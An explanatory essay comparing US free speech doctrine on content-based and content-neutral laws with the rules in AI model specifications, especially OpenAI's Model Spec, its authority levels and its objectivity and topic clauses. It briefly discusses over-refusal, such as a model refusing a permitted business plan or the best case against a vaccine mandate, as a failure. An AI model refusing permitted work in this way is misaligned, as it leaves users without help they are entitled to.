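# Content-neutral and content-based rules in AI model specifications

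## What a model specification is, and how free speech law sorts rules

A model specification is a document in which an AI developer states how its models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow, what they should refuse and how they should handle disputed subjects. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Some rules in these documents depend on what an output says, and others depend on how someone makes or presents it. A rule against election material would be the first kind, and a rule against imitating a real person's voice without a label would be the second. Over decades, United States courts have developed a similar distinction between "content-based" and "content-neutral" speech laws. These terms are useful for model rules too, although the First Amendment binds governments and not private developers.

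### How a written rule reaches a model

OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document that combines hard rules with defaults and gives every policy an authority level. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, bind both users and business customers. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else, so a user who wants a mocking roast will generally get one, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. Short sample exchanges show where the boundaries are. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the correct reply provides it without first asking the user to justify the business. Refusing a request that the rules permit, such as this one, is called an over-refusal.

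The specification describes the model and leaves out much of the product around it. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and the developer enforces it through monitoring, account bans and refusals. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's output and can block it before delivery. Suppose a customer wants a fake recording of a mayor. Under the specification, the model should decline to make it. If the model makes it anyway, a filter may block it. But suppose the customer obtains the audio with a spoken label, cuts the label off and posts the clip. Only the usage policy covers that, because the deception happens after the model has produced the audio.

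OpenAI calls the Model Spec an interface rather than an implementation, and says it is written mainly for people, not models. Staff write down the behaviour they want, usually aiming no more than three months ahead of what current models do. OpenAI then trains the model towards that behaviour, using different techniques for different parts of it. One technique, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the relevant written rules before it answers. The company also tests its models on a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. When a model's behaviour differs from the text, staff change one or the other.

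A model's behavior doesn't always match its specification, and OpenAI gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts the specification, and no training process covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong on new cases. For example, a developer might train a model against unlabelled voice imitations using examples that mostly feature politicians, and the model might learn to avoid politicians instead. It would then be following a rule about subject matter, although the written rule is still about form.

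### What the categories mean

Whether a content-based rule applies depends on the subject or message of the speech. Some content-based rules are viewpoint-based, which means they treat one side of a question differently from another, as a ban on criticising the government does. Others are topic rules, which restrict a whole subject whichever side the speaker takes. A model that refuses every question about elections follows a topic rule. A content-neutral rule applies regardless of subject or message and can be justified without referring to either. The standard example is a limit on the volume of loudspeakers.

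"Form rule" is a term of convenience that courts do not use. It covers any rule that depends on how somebody makes, presents or delivers an output, such as whether the output imitates a real person, passes for a real recording, hides its sponsor or lacks a provenance mark (a label, signed metadata or a statistical watermark that shows where content came from). A form rule is not necessarily content-neutral, because it can be limited to a particular topic.

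A model can also show favouritism when a rule's wording is even-handed. For example, it might write a joke about one party's leader but refuse the same joke about the other's. Testers check for this with a paired-prompt test, in which they send two requests that differ only in political side or target and compare the replies.

### The two levels of scrutiny

For a law, the category matters because it decides how hard a judge will look. Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny. The court presumes the law unconstitutional, and the government must prove two things:

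- the law serves a compelling interest;
- the law is narrowly tailored to that interest, so that no less restrictive means would do the job.

Few laws pass. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, and the version for rules about the time, place or manner of speech comes from the Supreme Court's *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). Such a rule must meet three conditions:

- its justification makes no reference to the content of the speech;
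- it is narrowly tailored to a significant government interest;
- it leaves open ample alternative channels for the same information.

*Ward* concerned rock concerts at a bandshell in New York's Central Park. After years of noise complaints, the city required performers to use its sound equipment and technician. An appeals court struck down the requirement because the city had less restrictive options, such as installing a volume limiter or telling the sponsor's technician to stay below a set volume. The Supreme Court reversed. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government need not choose the least restrictive option, as long as its interest would be served less well without the rule and the rule is not substantially broader than necessary. This looser tailoring requirement accounts for most of the practical difference between intermediate and strict scrutiny.

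In *Ward*, the Supreme Court also settled that a rule can be neutral even if it burdens some speakers more than others. Such a rule has an uneven effect, meaning that it is neutrally worded but applies to some groups more often than others. If one party's campaigns used far more synthetic video than the other's, a labelling law would burden that party more, but this alone would not make the law content-based.

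### Wording first, then purpose

In *Ward*, the Supreme Court treated the government's purpose as the controlling consideration, so a law that named particular subjects might avoid strict scrutiny if its aims were innocent. The Court rejected that possibility in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, sorted outdoor signs into 23 categories with different limits. An "ideological" sign could be up to twenty square feet and stay up indefinitely. A sign directing people to a church service could be up to six square feet and stay up only from twelve hours before the service until an hour after it. The town was not hostile to churches, but the Court held that a law that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny whatever the motive behind it. Gilbert lost, in part because a large ideological sign clutters a street and distracts drivers at least as much as a small directional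 one.

A broad reading of *Reed* put many ordinary rules at risk. Officials often have to read a sign to apply a rule about signs, and a federal appeals court concluded that this was enough to make a rule content-based. The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses digitise signs that advertised something on the same premises, but not billboards that advertised something elsewhere. A five-justice majority found the distinction neutral on its face, because officials read the sign only to work out where the advertised thing was, and the rule treated all subjects alike. The Court had long taken the same approach to rules on soliciting money, which officials cannot apply without hearing what the speaker says.

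The majority warned that a law does not become neutral by swapping an obvious subject-matter label for a "function or purpose" proxy that achieves the same result. Gilbert's category of political signs, which the town defined as signs designed to influence an election, was such a proxy. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, judged that the decision cut back the broad definition of content discrimination, "though likely only a bit". The dissenters thought it cut too much. Thomas (2022), dissenting in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC*, stood by the statement in *Reed* that a rule is content-based if it "draws distinctions based on the message a speaker conveys".

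Even when a law's wording is content-neutral, the Supreme Court also considers its purpose, as it did in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The government argued that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million American users, and that it could covertly manipulate what they saw by controlling the recommendation algorithm. The data reason applies whatever the videos are about, and the Court called it content-neutral. The manipulation reason is much harder to state without mentioning content, and the challengers argued that it called for strict scrutiny.

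The Court rested its analysis on the data reason, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It did not decide which test applies when a law has one neutral justification and one content-based justification. It found that even if the manipulation reason were content-based, the record supported the view that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. The law also singled out one company by name, which often signals hostility to what a speaker says. The Court accepted this because TikTok's special characteristics, namely its scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary, explained the difference in treatment.

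A law whose wording singles out a subject is content-based even if its purpose is neutral. Purpose affects the category only when the wording is neutral, in which case a content-based purpose makes the law content-based. The category does not always decide the result. In the TikTok case, the lower court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

### Taking sides, and two later rulings

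Viewpoint rules are the most suspect. Some speech, such as fraud, defamation and "fighting words" (face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence), falls into historic categories that governments may restrict because of its content. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992) the Court held that a government may not take sides by restricting only part of such a category. A legislature that punishes libel, for example, cannot punish only libel that criticises the government. *R.A.V.* does allow a government to single out part of a category for the same reason that the whole category lacks protection. Congress may therefore single out threats of violence against the President, because the harms that make threats punishable are especially serious in that case.

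In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court applied the rule against taking sides to a Colorado law on "conversion therapy". The law let a licensed counsellor support a minor's gay or transgender identity but forbade any attempt to change it, even through conversation alone. The Court held, eight to one, that this was viewpoint discrimination, that intermediate scrutiny was too lenient, and that Colorado could not avoid this result by calling talk "treatment" or "conduct". By the same reasoning, a legislature could not defend a ban on a kind of message by calling it a rule about format.

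*Chiles* left topic rules less settled. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a content-based law that took no side would raise a harder question. She added that the Court has often applied less demanding review where a law poses no realistic danger of suppressing ideas, as it did for a trademark restriction in 2024. Justice Breyer had gone further in *City of Austin*. Rules on drug labels, securities disclosures and robocalls all depend on content, and Breyer would have treated content discrimination as a rule of thumb rather than an automatic trigger for strict scrutiny.

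*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, also complicates *Reed*. Texas required websites with sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The law plainly singled out speech by its content, yet the Court found that it burdened adults only incidentally and survived intermediate scrutiny (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). Howe (2025), in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, quotes Kagan's dissent, which called for strict scrutiny because the burden depended on content. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court had applied a more demanding test to a comparable federal law in 2004. The exception is probably narrow, because it depends on material that the Constitution protects for adults but not for children, and political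 speech is not in that category.

### One rule in four drafts

Suppose a legislature worries about synthetic audio in an election for governor. It has four drafts in front of it:

- **Criticism ban:** nobody may produce synthetic audio that criticises or discredits a candidate.
- **Election ban:** nobody may produce synthetic audio about an election.
- **Imitation rule:** nobody may produce a realistic imitation of any real person's voice without a label.
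- **Candidates-only rule:** nobody may produce a realistic imitation of a candidate's voice without a label.

All four would stop a convincing fake in which a candidate admits to buying votes. They come apart on other clips.

| Clip | Criticism ban | Election ban | Imitation rule | Candidates-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's faked voice admits to buying votes, no label | barred | barred | barred | barred |
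| The same confession with a clear label | barred | barred | allowed | allowed |
| Candidate's faked voice asks for votes and praises her record, no label | allowed | barred | barred | barred |
| Invented narrator attacks the candidate's election pledges | barred | barred | allowed | allowed |
| Candidate's faked voice orders a pizza, no label | allowed | allowed | barred | barred |
| Footballer's faked voice recommends a bank, no label | allowed | allowed | barred | allowed |

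The criticism ban is viewpoint-based because it prohibits fakes that damage the candidate but allows fakes that flatter her. It would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. Limiting it to defamatory clips would not help, because *R.A.V.* forbids viewpoint discrimination even within defamation.

The election ban applies to all viewpoints, but it excludes a whole subject, so under *Reed* it also faces strict scrutiny. It is poorly tailored if the aim is to protect voters from deception, because it covers the labelled confession and the invented narrator, which do no harm. A labelling requirement would serve the same aim while restricting less speech. The ban would probably fail under Kagan's more relaxed approach too, because elections are the subject on which a government has the most to gain from silence.

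The imitation rule has the strongest case for intermediate scrutiny because it applies whether the voice imitated is a footballer's or a governor's, and whatever the fake voice says. Someone must listen to the clip to tell whose voice it copies, but after *City of Austin* that does not make the rule content-based. The rule also leaves speakers ample alternatives, since they can use the same words with a label or in another voice. It would therefore have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

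There are two respectable arguments for a stricter test, though. The first is that the harm comes from listeners believing something false, and the Supreme Court wrote in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) that a law aimed at the direct impact of speech on its audience would not be neutral. Protecting people from deception about who is speaking is more tied to content than keeping a park quiet or keeping data out of China. The second is that a label is compelled speech. The Court confirmed in *Chiles* that lighter review generally applies to laws requiring factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. That would help defend a labeling rule applied to a company selling voice clips, but would help much less if the rule were applied to a citizen posting satire. Later rulings on deepfake laws bear on how far these arguments succeed.

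The candidates-only rule is the disputed one. Its defenders can say that it depends on whose voice someone copies, not on what the voice says. It bars the pizza order as well as the confession, just as Austin's rule covered every off-premises billboard regardless of what it advertised. They can also cite the TikTok case to argue that a law may single someone out because of special characteristics. Candidates arguably have such a characteristic, because a voter who learns of the fake after polling day cannot vote again.

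Its critics have the stronger argument, on balance. "Candidate" is a status that exists only because of an election, and few people imitate a candidate's voice for reasons unrelated to one. The word therefore works much like Gilbert's "political sign", as a proxy for election speech. The TikTok comparison is also weak. TikTok was singled out because of a danger to data, which had nothing to do with anybody's message, whereas candidates are singled out because of the clip's effect on an election. *R.A.V.*'s allowance for threats against the President is a closer precedent, but it applies only within a category of speech that already lacks protection. It could support a special rule for fraudulent imitations of candidates, but it would not obviously support one for every unlabelled imitation, deceptive or not.

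The legislature limited the rule to candidates out of restraint, and the narrower rule does restrict less speech than the general one. But if the critics are right, that limit also makes the rule depend on the subject of the speech, so it must pass strict scrutiny, a harder test than the general rule would face.

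## Whether the legal reasons apply to a company's own model

The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so an AI developer choosing among the four drafts for its own model does not have to worry about strict scrutiny, whereas a legislature does. If the developer adopted the criticism ban without any government forcing it to, nobody could challenge the ban under the First Amendment.

### Why a developer may take sides

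The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) suggests that a state would also have trouble forbidding such a rule. In 2021 Texas barred large social media platforms from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a related law. Trade associations challenged both laws, and the Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on feeds such as Facebook's and had not examined everything else the laws covered. But five justices explained why the Texas law would probably fail as applied to those feeds.

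Justice Kagan's majority opinion started from older cases, which had ruled that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a Boston parade admit a gay and lesbian group whose message they did not want to carry. The Court reasoned that choosing which of other people's messages to present is expression, and that Facebook and YouTube do this when they apply their written standards to posts, even though they let nearly everything through. Texas said it aimed to prevent "viewpoint discrimination". The Court answered that this phrase describes what governments may not do, and that a state may not override private speakers to get a better ideological balance.

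It is unsettled how far this reasoning covers a chatbot. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, concurring, wrote that if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. But if they tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and let it decide what that means, she thought it less clear that any human being has made an expressive choice.

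Whether a state could order a developer to stop taking sides depends largely on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

### Whether a model's output is speech at all

The Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, applies the usual three categories to laws about AI. A law against AI making negative statements about the president is viewpoint-based. A law against AI discussing foreign policy is content-based but viewpoint-neutral. A pause on certain kinds of AI is content-neutral. Sunstein also counts a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral, because it depends on how someone made the clip rather than on its content, but he admits the question is "not entirely straightforward".

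Sunstein thinks AI has no more rights than a toaster, and that the rights belong to the people who use a model to say something and the people who want to read what it produces. To support readers' rights, he cites *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Belgian had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Court accepted that the case involved the professors' right to hear him. (The government still won, on grounds specific to immigration.) By the same reasoning, a ban on AI criticism of the president would be unconstitutional even if no human had written the criticism.

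*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that the output of general-purpose models is not speech. On its account, the First Amendment protects what a person intends to communicate, so a painting is speech but paint spilled on paper is not. A model intends nothing, and its developers do not know what it will produce. Because there is no speech, the paper argues, readers have no right to receive it. It allows that an output might be speech if the developer directed the model to produce it. Some of the paper's supporting claims are out of date, including a remark that calculators are better than language models at mathematics, but its legal argument depends on intention, not ability.

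Others find considerable human intention in these systems. Francesca Procaccini, a law professor, and Wendy Tam, a computer scientist, argue that people make expressive choices at every stage of designing and training a model, and that even its randomness is a design choice (their article is summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position, arguing that the First Amendment probably protects what people use language models to create, but not the models themselves as speakers.

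The middle position looks strongest. The argument from intention works well against treating the model as a speaker, but it is weak when a campaigner asks a model for a leaflet, edits the draft and prints it, because the campaigner plainly intends to say something.

Oddly, the sceptics' argument might also make the most openly partisan rules in a specification the hardest for a state to regulate. A written rule such as "never criticise this candidate" is a highly deliberate choice by the developer. On Barrett's reasoning, and on the exception that Atkinson and colleagues allow, it would have a better claim to protection than an instruction to be fair that left the details to the model. If courts decided that a model's output was not speech, the state would benefit most, because it would have to prove much less to order a model to be neutral or partisan.

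### Why some people still want neutrality

One reason is the developer's reach. Procaccini and Tam argue that a few companies' algorithms now shape much of what the public reads. According to Vanderbilt Law School, they compare choosing between platforms to choosing between public schools that all teach the same curriculum. They write mainly about social media feeds, but the comparison would also fit chatbots if the leading developers adopted similar rules.

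Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. That makes it hard for a legislature to do much about a dominant company's slant. Mei wants to rebuild the doctrine. Until that happens, a developer's voluntary commitment may be users' main protection.

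Users can also object to unequal treatment without claiming any right to the service. *Kenneth Karst's Equality as a Central Principle in the First Amendment* (Stone, 2008) illustrates this with *Schacht v. United States* (1970). Schacht was convicted for wearing an army uniform in a skit against the Vietnam War. Congress could have banned unauthorised uniforms altogether, but it had made an exception for theatrical productions that did not discredit the armed forces. The Court overturned his conviction and ruled that the government could not deny him the exception because of his message. Similarly, nobody has a right to a chatbot's jokes, but a user who can get a joke about one party's leader and not about the other's has a reasonable complaint.

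### Distortion of debate

Courts and scholars have given several reasons for distrusting content rules, and these apply to a private developer to different degrees. One is that content rules distort public debate. Stone's *Content Regulation and the First Amendment* (1983) is a leading source of this argument, and Kagan's *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996) sets it out and then criticises it. As written, a ban on all billboards handicaps every idea, while a ban on political billboards handicaps one subject and a ban on billboards for Democrats handicaps one side of an argument.

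How much a developer's rule distorts debate depends on how many people rely on its model. Suppose a town is voting on a new tax, and a model will write leaflets only in favour of it. If a tenth of the voters use that model, the opponents among them can easily switch to another. If most voters use it, or if rival developers have copied the rule, opponents of the tax lose a tool that its supporters still have.

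Kagan, then a law professor, doubted that distortion could explain the law. If only Democrats used billboards, a ban on all billboards would hurt them as much as a ban aimed at them, yet courts treat the two very differently. Stone agrees that the Court has seldom struck down neutral laws because of their unequal effects. Kagan also pointed out that calling a debate distorted requires some idea of what an undistorted one would look like. Property and contract law already give some speakers far more access to the public than others, so a rule that burdened the side with more access might make the debate more balanced.

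This problem is worse for a model than for a city. A city can compare its streets before and after a billboard ban, but a model has no neutral starting point, because its developer chose the training data and shaped the answers before anybody wrote a rule about leaflets. A developer accused of slanting its model can always say that it was correcting a slant in the data, and it might be right. Distortion is therefore a poor test of any particular rule, though it is a good reason to worry about a dominant developer.

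### The rule-maker's motive

Kagan preferred to explain free speech doctrine as a way to detect bad motives. Officials may not restrict speech because they disagree with it, because it threatens their hold on office or because the public finds its ideas offensive. They rarely admit to such motives, and legislators' motives differ, so judges look at what a law covers. If it singles out a subject or a viewpoint, they treat that as evidence of a bad motive and make the government justify the law. Kagan compared this to labour law, where an employee who presents suspicious facts can shift the burden of proof to the employer.

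Much of this does not carry over to a company. Disagreement with an idea is a good reason for a private speaker not to express it. Newspaper editors leave out ideas for that reason every day, and Kagan's opinion in *Moody*, written 28 years after her article, protects their right to do so.

The concern about self-interest applies better to a company's own model. A developer has products to sell and regulators to please. If its model would argue either side of any proposed regulation except regulation of AI, which it would only argue against, users would be right to be suspicious. Users cannot see the developer's deliberations, just as a judge cannot see a legislator's motives, but they can read the published rules and run paired-prompt tests. A neutrally worded rule makes favouritism easier to spot because any one-sided behaviour contradicts the text, though it does not prove that the developer's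 motives are good.

### Respect for the listener's judgment

When a government bans a message because people might believe it, the government treats them as unfit to decide for themselves. American courts have long resisted such bans. According to vLex's *First Amendment (Update 2)*, a legal reference entry, since 1951 the Supreme Court had not upheld a direct restriction on speech on the ground that the speech might persuade people to commit crimes.

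This reason applies to developers almost unchanged, because it does not depend on who makes the rule. If a user asks for the best case against a vaccine mandate and the model refuses because she might find it convincing, the developer is treating her much as a censor would. The refusal is still insulting, though less so because she can use another model.

The argument does not rule out every content rule. A developer that refuses to give bomb instructions is worried about what the reader might do with them, not what she might come to believe. The argument also supports some rules about form. A listener who hears an unlabelled cloned voice lacks a fact she needs to judge the message, so a labelling rule helps her decide for herself. The same concern justifies more caution when a user wants material to send to other people, who may not know how she made it.

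### Objections to neutral rules

Martin Redish, a legal scholar, argued in 1981 that the distinction between content-based and content-neutral laws is not what matters. In the passage that Kagan quotes, he wanted courts to ask how far a law "reduces the sum total of information or opinion disseminated". Neutral rules can do badly on this measure, since a ban on all billboards removes more speech than a ban on one party's billboards. Similarly, a developer that removed voice generation would be neutral about content but would prevent all the speech that users wanted to generate with it.

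The usual reply is that the amount of speech a rule restricts is not the only thing that matters. In *R.A.V.*, the city could have banned all fighting words but could not ban only the racist ones, which would make no sense if a narrower restriction were always better. A rule that applies to everyone also annoys the developer's best customers, so the developer has a reason to keep it narrow. This answers only part of the objection, because customer pressure protects popular uses, and a satirist with forty listeners exerts very little of it. So a developer that relies on neutral rules needs a separate check on their breadth, like the requirement in *Ward* that speakers have ample other ways to communicate.

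Another objection is that only forums need to be neutral, and a model is not a forum. It may be closer to an author, who is free to express opinions, or to a product such as a dishwasher, which only has to be safe and work properly.

Neither comparison fits all the jobs a model does. When it drafts a councillor's speech, the author is the councillor, and a model that helps only one party is like a word processor that will not print the other party's leaflets. Even as a product, it works badly for half of its buyers. The author comparison fits better when somebody asks for the model's own assessment of a policy, but developers tend to disclaim authorship. Atkinson and colleagues note that Google tells business customers that Gemini's suggestions do not represent Google's views. The law may let a company disclaim the output and still claim protection for its choices, since the Court in *Moody*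 did not require that anyone attribute the posts to the platform. But if a user complains of bias, a company that has said the output does not represent its views is not very convincing when it defends that output as its opinion.

The strongest objection to neutrality is that some content is harmful whatever its form. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous with a label on them. Defenders of neutrality can accept this. Sunstein points out that bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation and false commercial advertising are unprotected whether a person or an AI produces them. By analogy with *R.A.V.*, a neutral developer may refuse to write threats, but it should do so regardless of which party's politicians they target.

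Neutrality can make a rule worse, however, when the harmful content is one-sided by nature. Texas's solicitor general told the Court in *Moody* that a platform could remove all posts about Al-Qaeda, but could not remove only the posts that supported it. Under that rule, a model could not refuse to write an Al-Qaeda recruitment leaflet unless it also refused to help with a student's history essay about the group. A ban on recruiting for any terrorist group would be better, but it would still depend on what the text urges people to do. A sensible developer will have a few rules like this and should explain each one.

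### The human rights test

International human rights law offers a way of assessing such rules that does not turn on content neutrality. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, allows a state to restrict expression if the restriction meets these requirements:

- **Legality:** the rule is public and precise enough for people to know in advance what it forbids.
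- **Legitimate aim:** it protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the aim requires the restriction, no milder measure would achieve it, and the benefit justifies the cost to expression.

The treaty binds states, but companies should also respect human rights under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). The Oversight Board applies the same test when it reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

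Suppose a model will not write material urging people to drive an ethnic group out of their town, but will write material opposing this. An American statute with the same rule would be viewpoint-based. Much of the speech it banned would fall short of a threat or incitement to imminent violence, so the First Amendment would protect that speech, and courts would almost certainly strike down the statute.

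The rule has a good chance of passing the human rights test. Protecting the rights of others is a legitimate aim, and Article 20 of the treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of ethnic hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. (The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation to that article.) The rule must also be clear and leave room for novelists and historians, and it passes only if a milder response, such as adding counter-arguments, would not be enough. A narrow version could meet these requirements. A rule against "anything offensive about ethnic groups" would fail because it is vague and far too broad.

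A rule that stopped a model from discussing ethnic relations at all would take no side. That would be an improvement under American law, though the rule would still face strict scrutiny because it restricts a whole topic. Under the human rights test, it would be harder to defend than the original rule, because it would also silence people trying to protect the group.

For harmful content, the human rights test is the better guide, because applying it means considering the harm itself and who is burdened by preventing it. Its weakness is that a developer would have to judge whether its own rules are "necessary" and "proportionate", and one with strong political views could persuade itself that the arguments it dislikes are the harmful ones. Outsiders can check whether a rule names a particular side much more easily than whether it is necessary and proportionate.

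Legality may be the hardest requirement for a model to meet. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, studied Facebook's hate speech policy. The policy had become more precise over the years, but AI enforcement had made its application less predictable. The researchers argue that language models in effect apply "rules by the millions", vast numbers of tiny distinctions that escape ordinary oversight. Similarly, the developer might publish a clear rule on ethnic hatred, and users might still be unable to predict which requests the model would refuse.

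## Which kinds of rule the published specifications contain

AI developers publish both content-neutral and content-based rules. Developers mostly promise to treat all sides alike on ordinary politics, and some have dropped blanket bans on political material. They openly take sides on hatred and violent extremism. Rules on political persuasion fall in between, because they depend on how someone targets or disguises a message but often apply only when the message is political.

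### OpenAI's current text and its predecessors

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

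The reorganisation seems to have changed little about political speech, and the older clauses on extremism, hatred and political targeting probably survive in substance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI kept the same red lines, which include never using its models for terrorism or persecution, and essentially the same ranking of instructions. The quotations below are from the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

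In that edition, the authority levels work as follows:

- **Root:** nobody can override the clause.
- **System:** OpenAI can vary the clause, for example by product or by the user's age, but customers and users cannot.
- **Developer:** business customers, whom OpenAI calls developers, can override the clause, but users cannot.
- **User:** customers and users can override the clause if they do so explicitly.
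- **Guideline:** context alone can override the clause. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for some swearing.

The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had no separate system level and called the top level "platform". It already placed the rules on extremism, hateful content and political manipulation at that level, as Mowshowitz noted at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

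| Clause (October 2025) | What it covers | Kind of rule | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective point of view | The model's own answers to contested questions | Even-handed, with viewpoint-based exceptions | Users and customers, explicitly |
| Any point of an opinion spectrum | Requests to argue one side | Even-handed | Users and customers, explicitly |
| "No topic is off limits" | Sensitive or controversial subjects | A rule against topic rules | Users and customers, even by implication |
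| Erotica and gore | Sexual and very violent depictions | Topic rule | OpenAI only |
| Violent extremism | Praise, endorsement or aid | Viewpoint-based | Nobody |
| Hateful content | Language that demeans a protected group | Viewpoint-based | Nobody |
| Abuse | Gratuitous abuse of any individual | Content-based, whoever the target | Users and customers, explicitly |
| Targeted political manipulation | Political persuasion tailored to a person or group | Form rule limited to one topic | Nobody |
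| Preset voice | Synthetic speech in any voice except the selected one | Content-neutral form rule | OpenAI only |

Of these clauses, the three that nobody can override are all content-based. The only plainly content-neutral rule in the table is the one on voices, which applies whatever the voice says. OpenAI therefore allows its rule on political balance to be overridden but not its rules on certain messages, which is roughly the reverse of what American courts require of a legislature.

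### Objectivity and its exceptions

If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should by default describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. More generally, it should give the strongest arguments for each position on a disputed question. In OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy, the model mentions revenue and fairness as arguments for the tax, and discouraged investment and capital flight as arguments against it.

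This default governs what the model offers as its own answer. A user who wants one side's case can ask for it and should usually get it. OpenAI's samples include an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, a case for Stalin as a leader, and a critique of OpenAI for not releasing all its models openly. The last sample partly addresses the worry that a developer will use its model to protect its own interests, because it gives users a written commitment they can test.

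Business customers can go further. In one example, a customer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it answers "No" and gives reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows customers this freedom, though some intentional deception would break its usage policies. OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT, its own product, it will stop third parties from introducing biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A paired-prompt test could therefore find balance in ChatGPT and a strong slant in another company's product, even though both use the same model and neither breaks the specification.

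The 2026 revision keeps objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. Users and customers can still ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the model should not infer that they want one "merely from what it thinks they want to hear". This is mostly a clarification, since the 2025 text already required an explicit request, but it is useful because OpenAI also added guidance on how the model should use past conversations and memories. Suppose a user has often asked for help with a Republican campaign. Under the revised text, the model may use that history to understand a request about the campaign, but it should not give her a Republican answer when she asks whether a tariff will raise prices.

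Objectivity in this sense is not viewpoint neutrality. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When it describes a debate, it should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. A legislature that required speakers to do this would be discriminating by viewpoint, since "the Earth is flat" is also a viewpoint. OpenAI also makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that they are wrong.

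Few users would want a model to be neutral about slavery or the shape of the Earth, but it is hard to decide where the exceptions end. Many people on each side of the abortion debate believe that the other side wants to violate a fundamental right, and OpenAI's two examples do not show whether such disputes qualify. "Acceptance" is also ambiguous. Most voters may hold a view that most economists reject, and the model would describe the debate differently depending on whose acceptance it counted. The evidence standard is easier to defend because outsiders can check the model's claims against the research. It is harder to check a judgment that an issue has no legitimate second side, so critics can more easily accuse the developer of bias.

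### The rule against topic rules

When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it announced that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model does not cause significant harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gave bomb instructions and violations of privacy as examples of what the model should still refuse. The October 2025 text has a clause headed "No topic is off limits", under which the model should never avoid a subject solely because it is sensitive or controversial.

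The sample question is about Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI lists two bad answers: a refusal, and a cheerful description of the square's monuments and parades that never mentions the killings. By giving the second, a model could comply with a rule against refusals and still avoid the subject.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself an agenda, because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". American free speech law does not assume that a ban on a whole subject favours a side. OpenAI's argument is plausible when one side needs to change people's minds and the other does not. If a model will not discuss a proposed new tax, the people trying to persuade voters to adopt it probably lose more than the people defending current law.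 The argument is less convincing when neither side has an established position to defend, as in an open race for governor.

The clause is a guideline, the weakest level, so a bank can build a customer service assistant that avoids politics. The bank may not need to write an explicit instruction, because the setting makes the restriction obvious. That seems right for a bank, but it also means that a user cannot infer OpenAI's policy from a refusal in another company's product.

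National law can also narrow what the model discusses. Under a separate clause, the model should operate within the law of the place where OpenAI offers it, subject to the red lines. If that law requires the model to omit something OpenAI would otherwise allow, the model must disclose in each response what type of information it left out and why. The model can therefore apply a government's content-based rule, but a content-neutral rule requires it to tell users, who can then look elsewhere for the missing information.

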